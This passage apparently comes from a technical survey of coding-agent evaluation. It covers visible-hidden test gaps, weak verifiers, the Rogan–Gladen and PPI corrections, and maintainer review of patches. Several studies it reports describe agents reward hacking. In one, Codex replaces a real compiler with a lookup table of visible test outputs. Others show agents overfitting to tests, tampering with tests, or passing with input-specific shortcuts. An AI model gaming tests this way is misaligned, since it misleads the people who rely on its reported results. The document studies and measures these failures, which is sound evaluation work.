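Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with *SpecBench*, a set of 30 tasks in which an agent builds a complete system. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines for a JSON parser to about 110,000 for an operating-system kernel. The agent gets a written specification, starter code and an average of 59 visible tests, each checking one feature. The researchers then run an average of 93 hidden tests that combine these features. For a database, one visible test joins two tables and another groups rows, while a hidden test does both in a single query. The specification requires such combinations, and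 the reference solution passes both sets of tests.

For each finished program, the researchers calculate the visible-hidden gap:

Δ = visible score − hidden score

Each score is the fraction of tests passed, whereas pass@1 requires a program to pass every test, so Δ is not a difference between two pass@1 scores.

Zhao and colleagues tested Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source harness OpenCode with several other models. An outer program repeatedly asked the agent to improve its code, using one of three search methods. Scores on the tests the agent could see were close to the maximum in most settings, but scores on hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code's hidden scores were 43 to 48 points below its visible scores under all three methods. Models that did worse on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, reached about the same visible scores as stronger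 models but had lower hidden scores. A company that switched to a cheaper model could therefore lose quality without seeing any change in its visible scores.

The worst gaps were on the largest tasks. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. (The paper's abstract gives the figure as 28, without the qualification that it describes the worst cases.) The worst-case gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. Size is a weak predictor, though, accounting for about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Some of the large tasks also have few hidden tests. The SQL database has only 11, so each test changes its score by about 9 points.

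More searching didn't reliably close the gap between visible and hidden test scores, and in several settings the gap grew. On the C compiler task, Codex wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same search, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. A candidate that just looked up each program in this table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Because the search kept the candidate with the highest visible score, it returned the lookup table and discarded the real compiler.

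An earlier study by the same group, included as an appendix, followed agents over 100 steps as they sped up 43 GPU programs called kernels. The visible score timed the kernel alone, and the hidden score timed the training of a whole model that used it. The kernel got faster without speeding up training on 26.4% of tasks after 10 steps and 57.8% after 100. The researchers count all of these cases as reward hacking, but some of the kernels may have been legitimate improvements to a part of training that takes little of the total time.

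Zhao and colleagues got mixed results when they added visible tests that combined features. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. With more tests, an agent can find out what is missing, but it may still be unable to build it.

### Is every gap reward hacking?

Zhao and colleagues call Δ the "reward hacking gap" and treat any positive value as a sign that the agent gamed the visible tests. The lookup table is a clear case, but deliberate exploits were rare among the programs they classified. Much more often, the features worked separately but failed together. On the database task, for example, the code that grouped rows often couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. The researchers say this is not deliberate hacking, and a careless human programmer could easily make the same mistake.

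A compiler that was not built for SpecBench also showed a gap between visible and hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it under human supervision, and the compiler's developers tested it on the GCC torture suite, a public collection of over 900 C programs. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. In nearly all its failures, it did not reject an invalid program, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. The torture suite contains only valid programs, so it could not have revealed this weakness.

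The 14.5-point gap probably understates the problem, because 150 of the 299 hidden tests came from the torture suite, which this compiler's developers could see. If the compiler passes all 150, as it should, it passed only about 99 of the other 149, or 66%, and the gap on tests that were really hidden is about 31 points. Pass@1 would show no gap, because the compiler failed at least one test in each suite and would score zero on both.

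During training, honest mistakes can also look like hacking. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers trained models on about 750 coding problems using verifiers with deliberate weaknesses. They also scored the same programs with a secure verifier and used the difference to detect hacking. But many of the apparent hacks were "honest but buggy attempts" that the weak verifiers had passed. The models, from the Qwen 3 family, learned to exploit the weaknesses very slowly unless the researchers told them to look for exploits.

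Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) examined such cases by hand in *EVILGENIE*. They gave Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI 154 hard programming-contest problems, in folders where the agents could read and edit the tests. They hid a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to 10, from the agents. Of the 462 submissions, 14 passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. The table shows how they classified these submissions. In nine of the problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement, so the table lists those separately.

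| Reason for failing hidden tests | 145 clear problems | 9 flawed problems |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, such as stored answers | 2 | 5 |
| A shortcut that works only on some inputs | 3 | 0 |
| Honest error or a program that was too slow | 4 | 0 |

Only two of the nine gaps on the clear problems came from hacking. Most hacking happened on problems where an honest solution could hardly pass.

The hidden tests also missed some bad work. Three of Claude Code's submissions used a shortcut that passed every visible and hidden test. A shortcut of this kind might compute the answer properly for small inputs and print 0 for large ones, because 0 is usually right. Gabor and colleagues drew the hidden tests from the same pool as the visible ones, so a bias in the pool affected both.

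A language model that read each problem and submission was better at spotting hacks. On the clear problems, GPT-5 caught every known hack and wrongly flagged one submission, and the hidden tests added little to its verdicts. But the sample contained only 12 known hacks, and Gabor and colleagues only spot-checked the submissions that no automatic method had flagged. They also note that other researchers had less success with model judges on larger projects.

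A judge is useful for finding out why an agent failed. Held-out pass@1 doesn't depend on the reason, because a program that stores the answers to the visible tests and a program with an ordinary bug should both fail the hidden ones. The gap between the visible and hidden scores shows how far the visible score overstates the hidden one, but not how much of the difference is due to cheating.

### Visible tests also help the agent

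To find out whether an agent would have done better without the visible tests, researchers need to compare it with an agent that never saw them, because the gap alone doesn't show this. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, using 31 small Python tasks, such as checking whether a web address is safe. Each task had visible and hidden tests of both function and security. The hidden tests covered different kinds of behaviour and attack from the visible ones, not just different values.

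In one condition, models received only the task description. In a second, they also received all the visible tests. In a third, they wrote a program first and could then revise it up to twice after seeing which visible tests had failed. Each condition had 465 attempts across several models and repetitions. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

| What the model received | Passed visible tests | Of these, failed hidden tests | Passed both |
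|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 213 | 12 (5.6%) | 201 |
| Description and all visible tests | 389 | 73 (18.8%) | 316 |
| Description, then all test failures | 360 | 49 (13.6%) | 311 |
| Description, then selected test failures | 360 | 50 (13.9%) | 310 |

The 5.6% is a baseline for the effect of incomplete tests, because those models never saw the tests and couldn't have worked towards them. Showing the tests in advance added 176 passes on the visible tests, of which 115 also passed the hidden tests. About two-thirds of the improvement was therefore real, and the rest was an increase in false passes.

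The failure rates could be higher even if the models didn't write code to fit the visible tests. A model without help mostly passes the easy tasks, where few wrong programs pass. With help, it also passes some harder ones, where w is larger relative to g. Liang and colleagues pooled very different models and tasks for these counts, and none of their comparisons between methods was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Showing models the tests lowered their success on the hidden tests in two of the nine combinations of benchmark and model. Still, the results suggest that developers should usually give agents tests and score them on different ones.

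The same problem can occur when a coding agent writes a prompt instead of code. In *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*, Rehan (2026) had one coding agent turn written specifications into tests for four task agents, with jobs such as customer support and data analysis. Another coding agent revised each task agent's prompt until it passed the visible tests. The hidden tests included reworded requests and borderline cases, such as an order worth exactly the refund limit. When the revisions succeeded, the task agents passed an average of 97% of the hidden tests. Rehan then changed the specifications and had the coding agent update the prompts. Only 7 of the 12 attempts passed all the visible tests, and those passed an average of 78% of the hidden ones. Seven runs are too few for a precise estimate, but a team that relied on the visible tests would have thought all seven prompts were ready.

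Tests that an agent writes for itself don't solve the problem. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* by Cuadron and Gupta (2026) found that agents declare work done once their own tests pass, even when those tests miss a mistake.

### Training on a weak verifier

In most of the studies above, the model stayed the same while the agent improved a program or a prompt. Reinforcement learning, which EleutherAI used, changes the model by making it more likely to repeat attempts that the verifier accepted. The training score counts as a visible score, even if the model never reads a test, because the verifier's verdicts shape the model's behaviour.

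The effect of the verifier's errors depends on whether they are random or repeated. With random errors, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) argues, training helps only if

J = P(accept | correct) − P(accept | wrong)

is above zero. If a verifier accepts 90% of correct programs and 30% of wrong ones, J is 0.6. A correct program then earns 0.6 more reward than a wrong one on average, so training still moves in the right direction, though more slowly than with a perfect verifier.

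In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, and randomly corrupted some of the rewards. With error rates of up to 20%, the average validation score stayed within 1 point of the score without added errors, and at 30% it stayed within about 2 points. The confidence intervals allow for larger losses, so these results don't establish a safe error rate.

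A weak test suite makes a different kind of error because it accepts the same wrong program every time, so that program earns as much reward as a correct one. J can be high for the whole verifier but is effectively zero for this program. In the simplest case, training raises the probability of every accepted program in the same proportion, so the share of accepted programs that are correct stays at g/(g + w). The training score can then approach 100% while the hidden score stalls well below it.

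In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested whether this matters in practice. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 MBPP tasks, with the same settings, for 400 steps. One copy earned rewards by passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other by passing a separate set of about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Zhang repeated the experiment with five random seeds and scored both copies on new tasks, using the larger kind of test suite.

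The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. On the new tasks, the models trained on the weak and the stronger tests both improved on the original model, and the one trained on the stronger tests finished only 0.20 points ahead (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). A developer who watched only the training score would have overestimated the model's ability by about 8 points, but training on the weak tests reduced its real improvement little, if at all.

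Zhang also examined all 2,821 attempts that earned rewards by passing the original tests but failed the larger suite. About 48% were verified as wrong. The rest were not, which suggests that the larger suite had faults of its own. The rate of false passes didn't grow during training, and the untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs. The model therefore seems to have kept old mistakes that earned rewards, with no sign that it learned to look for weak tests.

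Zhang used small models, short tasks and short training runs, and makes no claim beyond them. He cites controlled arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues (2026) in which repeated false passes caused anything from an early plateau to a collapse in performance. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and similarly concluded that random errors mostly slow learning, but that false passes a model can learn to trigger can cause a plateau or collapse, sometimes even if they are rare at first. Zhang's model may have avoided both because it never learned to produce such passes more often.

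A more capable agent has more ways to pass tests without solving the task. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reviewed how Qwen's coding agents behaved on training tasks taken from real software projects. In 30% of attempts, the agent overfitted to visible tests. These attempts passed the verifier 51.6% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts, perhaps because agents resort to overfitting on tasks they find hard. Other attempts passed by finding the original solution or tampering with the tests.

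The Qwen Team responded by using a model to filter out tasks whose tests don't match their instructions, and by monitoring the agent's actions. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks that the agent solved by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share it solved cleanly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If these shares cover all the accepted attempts, the raw score fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so someone who judged the change by that score would have rejected it even though clean success rose by 20 points. The team measured its own models and decided what counted as hacking, so an independent check would be valuable, but the difference is much too large to be random variation between runs.

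### Choosing a winner on a reused hidden set

Developers can also overfit to tests that the agent never sees. Suppose a team writes 20 versions of a prompt, runs each one once on the same 500 hidden tasks and keeps the version with the highest score. If all 20 are equally good and scores vary between runs by a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, the winner will on average look about 2.8 points better than it is. With 100 versions, it would look about 3.8 points better.

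Choosing this way is also unreliable when one version really is better. If one of the 20 has a true score 1 point above the rest, it will come first only about 15% of the time.

Running the winning version again gives a fair estimate of its pass@1 on those 500 tasks, because the lucky run no longer counts. The rerun doesn't correct for a prompt that happens to suit those tasks. To correct for that, the team needs tasks that played no part in the choice. Once it uses their results to choose another version, it needs new tasks again.

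A self-improving agent can repeat this mistake hundreds of times without anyone noticing. It proposes a change to its own prompt or code, tests the change on a small set of questions, and keeps it if the score rises. *PACE*, by the independent researcher ZayxShawn (2026), compares this to a scientist who tests many hypotheses on the same data and publishes whatever looks significant. On 40 questions, one extra correct answer raises the score by 2.5 points, and an agent that answers partly at random will often get one by luck.

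PACE replaces the rule with a stricter test. Like McNemar's test, it compares the old and new versions only on the questions where one is right and the other wrong. It treats these questions as bets. The new version starts with a stake of E = 1, and after each question

E becomes E × 1.5 if only the new version was right, and E × 0.5 if only the old version was right

The agent accepts the change once E reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row, or ten wins and one loss. If the questions run out first, it rejects the change. If the new version is no better, each bet is at best fair, so the chance that E ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This limit holds even if the agent checks E after every question and stops as soon as E reaches 20, which would invalidate an ordinary significance test.

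ZayxShawn tested both rules on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. A separate model suggested edits to a prompt for school arithmetic problems, and the agent used the same 40 questions to judge every edit. ZayxShawn then checked each accepted edit on 120 other questions. In one experiment where no large improvement was available, agents that kept any edit with a higher score accepted 13 to 21 edits per run. Of these edits, 72% to 100% did not improve accuracy on the other questions, and the smallest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 points. With PACE, the agents accepted fewer than one edit per run on average, and their accuracy stayed about the same.

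In another experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the prompt, so removing it was a real improvement. Agents using PACE made only that change, while agents using the simple rule made about three changes per run, of which 30% to 42% were useless or harmful. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of questions did as well as PACE, so much of the benefit comes from requiring strong evidence. But when the planted instruction was milder, this requirement led to a smaller gain in accuracy, 14 points with PACE compared with 18 under the simple rule.

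The 1-in-20 limit applies to each proposed change, not to the whole run. An agent that tests 100 useless changes could accept up to five of them on average. ZayxShawn also has no proof that the limit holds for changes shaped by earlier results on the same questions. The experiments covered only small models and edits to prompts.

PACE also can't correct for weak tests. In the SpecBench example, the lookup table passed about 20 more of the 46 visible tests than the real compiler did. An agent using PACE to compare the two on those tests would have accepted the lookup table.

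## How do a verifier's errors change the score?

False passes raise a score and false fails lower it. The combined effect follows the same identity as agents' claims of success, with the verifier's verdict in place of the claim. Let h now be the true success rate, a the chance that the verifier accepts correct work, and b the chance that it accepts wrong work. The measured score is then

M = a·h + b·(1 − h)

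Correct work makes up a share h of the attempts and adds a·h to the score, and wrong work adds b·(1 − h). Anyone who knows a and b can solve the equation for the true success rate:

h = (M − b) / (a − b)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from a screening test that misses some patients and wrongly flags some healthy people.

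The same score can come from very different true success rates. If the verifier accepts 95% of correct work and 20% of wrong work, a score of 60% means that the true success rate, h, is 53%. If it accepts 80% of correct work and 5% of wrong work, the same score means that h is 73%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an imperfect verifier overstates the scores of weak agents and understates those of strong ones. The two errors cancel when h = b/(b + 1 − a). For the lenient verifier in the example, that point is 80%, so it overstates the score of every agent below that level. For the strict one, it is 20%, so it understates the score of every agent above that level, which includes nearly every agent worth using.

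A score can therefore be nearly right even when many verdicts are wrong. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a language model that checked whether recommended items existed in a catalogue made 24 errors. Of these, 16 went one way and 8 the other, so they partly cancelled out and changed the overall rate by only 4 points.

### Comparing two agents

If a and b are the same for agents A and B, the difference between their scores is

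M_A − M_B = (a − b) × (h_A − h_B)

If a is greater than b, the better agent still scores higher, but its lead shrinks. With a − b = 0.75, a true improvement of 2 points appears as 1.5 points. At a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting it then takes 16 runs of each agent instead of 9, by the earlier formula for the number of runs.

If a verifier's error rates differ between two agents, the worse agent can get the higher score. If the verifier accepts all correct work, an agent with a true success rate of 50% scores 65% when 30% of its wrong work also passes. An agent with a true success rate of 58% scores only 62.2% when 10% of its wrong work passes.

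A verifier's error rates can differ between two agents even when the tests are identical. Imagine a benchmark in which a fifth of the tasks have tests so weak that any program passes, while the other tests are perfect. Then b is 1 for an agent that writes wrong programs only on the weakly tested tasks, and 0 for an agent that writes them only on the others. Both a and b therefore depend on the agent and the tasks as well as the verifier.

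*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a real example of a judge reversing the ranking of two models. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. A third model, Mistral Large, read their reasoning with the final answer removed and judged whether it led to the correct option. Gemma was right on 76.6% of the test questions and Qwen on 71.8%, but the judge accepted 69.9% of Gemma's responses and 82.6% of Qwen's. The main cause was false fails. On the questions used to measure the judge's errors, it accepted 99% of Qwen's correct responses but only 75% of Gemma's.

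### When a pass is weak evidence

A user who receives accepted work wants to know how likely it is to be right. That chance is the g/(g + w) given earlier, extended to allow for false fails:

P(correct | accepted) = a·h / (a·h + b·(1 − h))

If a verifier accepts 95% of correct solutions (a = 0.95) and 10% of incorrect ones (b = 0.10), and an agent truly solves 60% of its tasks, then 93% of its accepted solutions are correct. On hard tasks, where the agent solves only 10%, 51% of its accepted solutions are correct, and its score is 18.5%, nearly twice its true success rate.

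A verifier good enough for an easy benchmark may therefore be too weak for a harder one, even if it is no more likely to accept wrong work. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same relationship for models that solve mathematics problems. The less capable the model, the larger the share of its accepted solutions that are wrong.

### Tasks that no correct solution can pass

Some tests check for something the task description doesn't specify. If this makes 10% of a benchmark's tasks impossible to pass honestly, a perfect agent scores 90%. An agent that scores 93% must have passed some of those tasks by other means, such as remembering the original solution. Near this limit, a small gain is as likely to come from knowing the tests as from better programming.

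More attempts don't help an honest agent with such tasks, but they do help when the verifier rejects correct work at random or rejects only some correct solutions, because a later solution may pass. For this reason, *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) treats false fails as the lesser problem for systems that can try again. The paper says a verifier might reject every correct solution to a task, but that it is unclear whether this happens in practice. The scikit-learn task described earlier, with its undisclosed warning text, comes very close.

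### False passes over many attempts

False passes accumulate in pass@k, because one accepted attempt is enough. Suppose an agent never succeeds at a task, but each attempt has an independent 5% chance of a false pass. Its pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@20 is

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

At 100 attempts the figure is over 99%, although the agent still can't do the task.

The calculation holds only if the attempts are independent. If the 5% comes instead from tests that accept every program on one task in twenty and reject every wrong program on the rest, pass@k stays at 5% however large k is. Real test suites fall somewhere between these cases. They give the same wrong program the same result every time, but an agent that keeps making different mistakes may eventually make one that the tests miss.

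Even rare false passes can matter when k is large. If a verifier has a 1-in-1,000 chance of wrongly passing each attempt, a model's pass@256 on tasks it can never solve is 23%. This supports the earlier objection that pass@k can credit lucky guesses at large k.

Pass^k has the opposite weakness, because a single false rejection among the k attempts counts as a failure. If an agent always succeeds but unreliable tests randomly reject 5% of its attempts, its pass^5 is 0.95^5, or about 77%, which makes the agent look inconsistent.

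### Resampling until something passes

Some systems, like the drafting agent in the previous section, generate solutions until one passes the verifier and give that one to the user. Stroebl and colleagues gave the first full account of how false passes limit this method. More attempts raise the chance that a solution passes, but they can't make an accepted solution more likely to be correct.

The researchers used the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP to accept or reject programs. They then checked the accepted programs with much larger test suites, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. In one HumanEval problem, a model had to return the positive numbers in a list, but its program also rounded them down to whole numbers. The original tests missed this error because their lists contained only whole numbers.

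They generated at least 200 programs per problem with each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+ to estimate each model's accuracy with unlimited attempts. A larger share of the weaker models' accepted programs were false passes. Several of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a much stronger model, even with unlimited attempts.

The researchers suggest that weaker models understand the problems less well and so write more fragile programs. That may be true, but the formula for accepted work predicts the same pattern even if wrong programs pass at the same rate for every model, because a weaker model writes more wrong programs for each correct one.

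Their theoretical model explains why extra attempts become less valuable. It treats 58% of problems as easy and 42% as hard. With values measured for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, an attempt is correct 87% of the time on easy problems and 13% on hard ones. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. For each attempt, the table covers only the problems on which no earlier attempt has passed the tests.

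| Attempt | Share of remaining problems that are hard | Chance of a correct pass | Chance of a false pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 83% | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 97% | 15% | 21% |

The first attempt solves most of the easy problems, so later attempts mostly go to hard ones, where wrong programs are common. By the third attempt, a newly accepted program is more likely to be wrong than correct. With unlimited attempts, every problem ends with an accepted program, but only 72% of those programs are correct.

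It may be best to stop much earlier, because a hidden bug can do more harm than admitting failure. If a false pass does as much harm as a correct program does good, this system should stop after two attempts. One experiment used real programs from four models and treated a false pass as doing four times as much harm as a correct program does good. The best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models. For some models, the best number was zero when the harm from a false pass was set high enough.

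These results come from short functions and old models, and the right penalty for a false pass depends on the application. For the Code Llama and Command models, the share of false passes rose slowly with more attempts, so the best number of attempts was often much higher when the penalty was small. Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain why these models differed. But the ceiling doesn't depend on the model's age, because it exists whenever the system can't distinguish false passes from correct ones.

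Later work states more exactly when the ceiling matters. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) considers a system that makes N attempts at a task and submits a random one from those the verifier accepted. If s = a·h + b·(1 − h) is the chance that one attempt passes, the system's chance of success is

(a·h / s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

averaged over tasks. A larger N raises only the second factor, the chance that anything passes. The first factor, the share of accepted work that is correct, sets the ceiling. False passes can cost at most N times the average b, so with b = 0.5% and five attempts the loss is at most 2.5 points. A system that makes a few attempts can often treat such a verifier as perfect, but one that makes hundreds cannot.

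Checking each solution twice may not help much, because the two verdicts are not independent. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) adds that the loss also depends on how well a model's attempts cover the good solutions, so a better verifier alone may not eliminate it.

### When the correction fails

The Rogan–Gladen formula is exact if the values of a and b are correct, but an evaluator can't work them out from a benchmark score alone. An evaluator who knows only rough limits on a and b can calculate a range for the true success rate. If a is between 0.8 and 1 and b is between 0 and 0.2, a score of 60% means the true success rate is between 50% and 75%.

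As with estimates based on agents' claims, the correction becomes unstable when a and b are close. With a − b = 0.1, a 1-point error in the score changes the estimate of h by 10 points. If a equals b, the verdicts contain no information about success.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a case close to this extreme. An automatic gate passed all 100 test conversations with a deployed agent that took food and drink orders, but people who read the transcripts confirmed 23 distinct defects, such as problems with confirming an order. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. A language model also scored the agent's quality, but its scores had no effect on the gate. The correction can't lower the gate's perfect score, whatever values of a and b the evaluator enters.

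Poor estimates of a and b can produce impossible results. In the catalogue study, one dataset had only three labelled examples of items missing from the catalogue, and three of its four rates fell below zero after correction. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the method more carefully to a language model that judged whether pairs of review comments made the same point. The paper estimates the model's error rates from 164 labelled pairs, then varies those rates along with the data in 10,000 simulations, so that the final intervals reflect uncertainty in both. It still has to assume that the error rates are the same across all 65,704 pairs.

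The error rates must also use the same unit as the score. Zhang and colleagues measured the share of recurring kinds of problem that the gate caught (2 of 9 in one batch), not the share of faulty replies, so they offer their correction only as an illustration. If a gate that catches about a fifth of faults reports a fault rate of 10%, the true rate could be from 29% to 56%, depending on how often the gate raises false alarms.

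An evaluator can also go wrong by measuring a and b on one agent and applying them to another. In the earlier example, the weaker agent scored 65% because its wrong work passed 30% of the time. Correcting that score with the other agent's rate of 10% gives 61%, still above the better agent's 58%. Using the same rates for both agents can never correct a reversed ranking, because both scores get the same adjustment. That adjustment divides the difference between the scores by a − b, which makes the weaker agent's lead look larger.

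### Combining hand labels with automatic verdicts

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) estimates h without estimating a and b. People judge a random sample of attempts, and the evaluator uses their judgments to measure the verifier's average error. Suppose the verifier accepts 60% of all attempts. In the sample it accepts 62%, but people find that only 55% are correct. The verifier's acceptance rate in the sample is 7 points too high, so the estimate of h is 60% minus 7 points, or 53%.

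The sample can be too small to measure this error well. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the share of the sample that people judged correct, and adjusts it for how the sample differs from the other attempts:

estimate of h = people's rate in the sample + λ × (verifier's rate elsewhere − verifier's rate in the sample)

The weight λ depends on how informative the verifier is. If the verdicts are uninformative, λ is 0 and the estimate uses only the hand labels. When λ is 1, the estimate is ordinary PPI.

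*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance of each method. The table applies its formulas to 500 attempts, and people label a random 200 of them. The verifier has a = 0.95 and b = 0.20, and the true success rate is 53.3%.

| Method | Expected result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 60% | ±4.3 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 53.3% | ±9.4 points |
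| PPI | 53.3% | ±7.3 points |
| The 200 hand labels alone | 53.3% | ±6.9 points |
| PPI++ | 53.3% | ±5.6 points |
| Hand labels on all 500 | 53.3% | ±4.4 points |

The raw score has the narrowest interval, but that interval is centred on the wrong value. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives a less precise estimate than the hand labels alone. Lee and colleagues found the same for all seven language-model judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses. This held even assuming unlimited automatic verdicts. On an easier benchmark, one judge was accurate enough for the correction to be worthwhile.

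Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer Rogan–Gladen, because PPI can fail when the labelled attempts have a different true success rate from the rest. If people labelled an old agent's attempts and the new agent succeeds more often, the verifier's average error changes even when a and b don't. Rogan–Gladen remains valid in that case, so evaluators could save money by reusing old labels.

Fiedler tested that shortcut on the Gemma and Qwen models, correcting both models' scores with error rates measured on Qwen. Mistral Large was the judge. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

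| Method | Mathematics (true lead +0.3) | Biology (true lead +4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates, twice the labels | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

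In biology, the shared correction more than doubled the error of the raw verdicts and gave an interval that excluded the truth by a wide margin. Measuring each model's error rates separately removed the false confidence but made the interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ identified the right leader with the same number of labels as the shared correction, although it overstated the lead. With a judge this poor, PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled questions, and Gemma probably did unusually well on those by chance.

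Fiedler recommends checking how large a − b is for each model, and whether it differs between them, before trusting a corrected comparison. In biology, both checks clearly showed a problem, since a − b was only 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. In mathematics, the values were 0.40 and 0.52, a difference that was not statistically significant, yet the shared correction still produced a confident lead for Qwen where there was almost none. Passing the checks is therefore not enough to trust the comparison when two models are close.

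Collecting separate labels for each agent and using PPI++ seems the safest choice on this evidence, though the evidence comes from language-model judges and exam questions, not test suites. Labeling would also take much more work for coding agents, since someone has to read or test a whole patch. Human labels can also be wrong. When two reviewers independently checked 80 of the ordering agent's conversations, they disagreed on eight, and in seven of those one reviewer had missed a real defect.

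## How often do hidden tests give the wrong verdict?

Correcting a score requires the verifier's error rates, a and b, but audits of coding benchmarks rarely report them. They usually report the share of accepted patches that are wrong, or the share of tasks with unfair tests. Neither figure can be used directly in the formulas. For example, an unfair test can still accept most correct patches if most programmers happen to make the choice it requires.

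False passes are easier to prove than false fails. A single input on which an accepted program breaks the specification shows that the tests missed a bug. But as Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, a rejection alone doesn't show whether the patch is wrong or was wrongly rejected. To find out, someone has to judge the patch against an issue written in everyday language.

### Wrong patches that pass

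One SWE-bench Pro task is to add a cache to a project called flipt. The hidden tests check only what happens when the cache runs into an error. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a cache that never stores or finds anything would pass.

To estimate how often wrong code passes, researchers have usually written more tests and counted how many accepted programs then fail. EvalPlus (2023) did this for HumanEval, producing the larger test suite that Stroebl and colleagues later used. For SWE-bench, UTBoost (2025) added tests written by a language model. PatchDiff (2026) generated tests on which an agent's patch and the human fix behave differently, though such a difference isn't always a bug.

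SWE-ABS (2026) added tests for code that the existing tests never reached, then generated plausible but wrong patches and wrote tests to reject them. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) used its verdicts on the 30 highest-scoring submissions to SWE-bench Verified. The strengthened tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's accepted patches, with a range of 10.8% to 23.2% across the 30 agents. At the median rate, an agent that scores 78%, typical of the top ten, would drop about 14 points to 64%.

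The real loss is probably smaller, because added tests can be unfair too. Brand and Denain warn that new tests that only the original fix can pass would make a task harder or even impossible. In the training experiment described earlier, Zhang could confirm only about half of the apparent false passes as wrong. If the same proportion held here, the agent would lose 7 points.

Hidden tests can reverse a ranking if they misjudge some agents more often than others, and the differences in error rate between agents are larger than chance would produce. When Dong and colleagues corrected the verdicts, the group of agents statistically tied for first place shrank from 23 to 5. But the correction did little to settle the order of close competitors. It reversed 8 of the 18 pairs of neighbouring agents whose scores had differed, and deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many.

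### What maintainers would merge

More tests can reveal faulty behaviour, but a project's maintainers also care about how the code is written. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, published a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 agent-written patches for 95 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Two of the maintainers were from scikit-learn, one was from Sphinx, a documentation tool, and one was from pytest, a testing tool. The patches came from GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, from 3.5 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5, all released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The hidden tests had accepted 265 of the patches. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to look for false fails.

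The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They could accept a patch or request changes, and had to give their main reason for any rejection. They couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks, so METR told them the patches had passed tests. METR also removed leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, both of which favoured the agents.

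Maintainers don't always agree about what to merge, so METR also gave them 47 original human patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. For example, a model whose patches the maintainers would merge on 34% of tasks gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

After this adjustment, the merge rate averaged 24.2 points below the hidden-test score (standard error 2.7 points). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for noise in their decisions.

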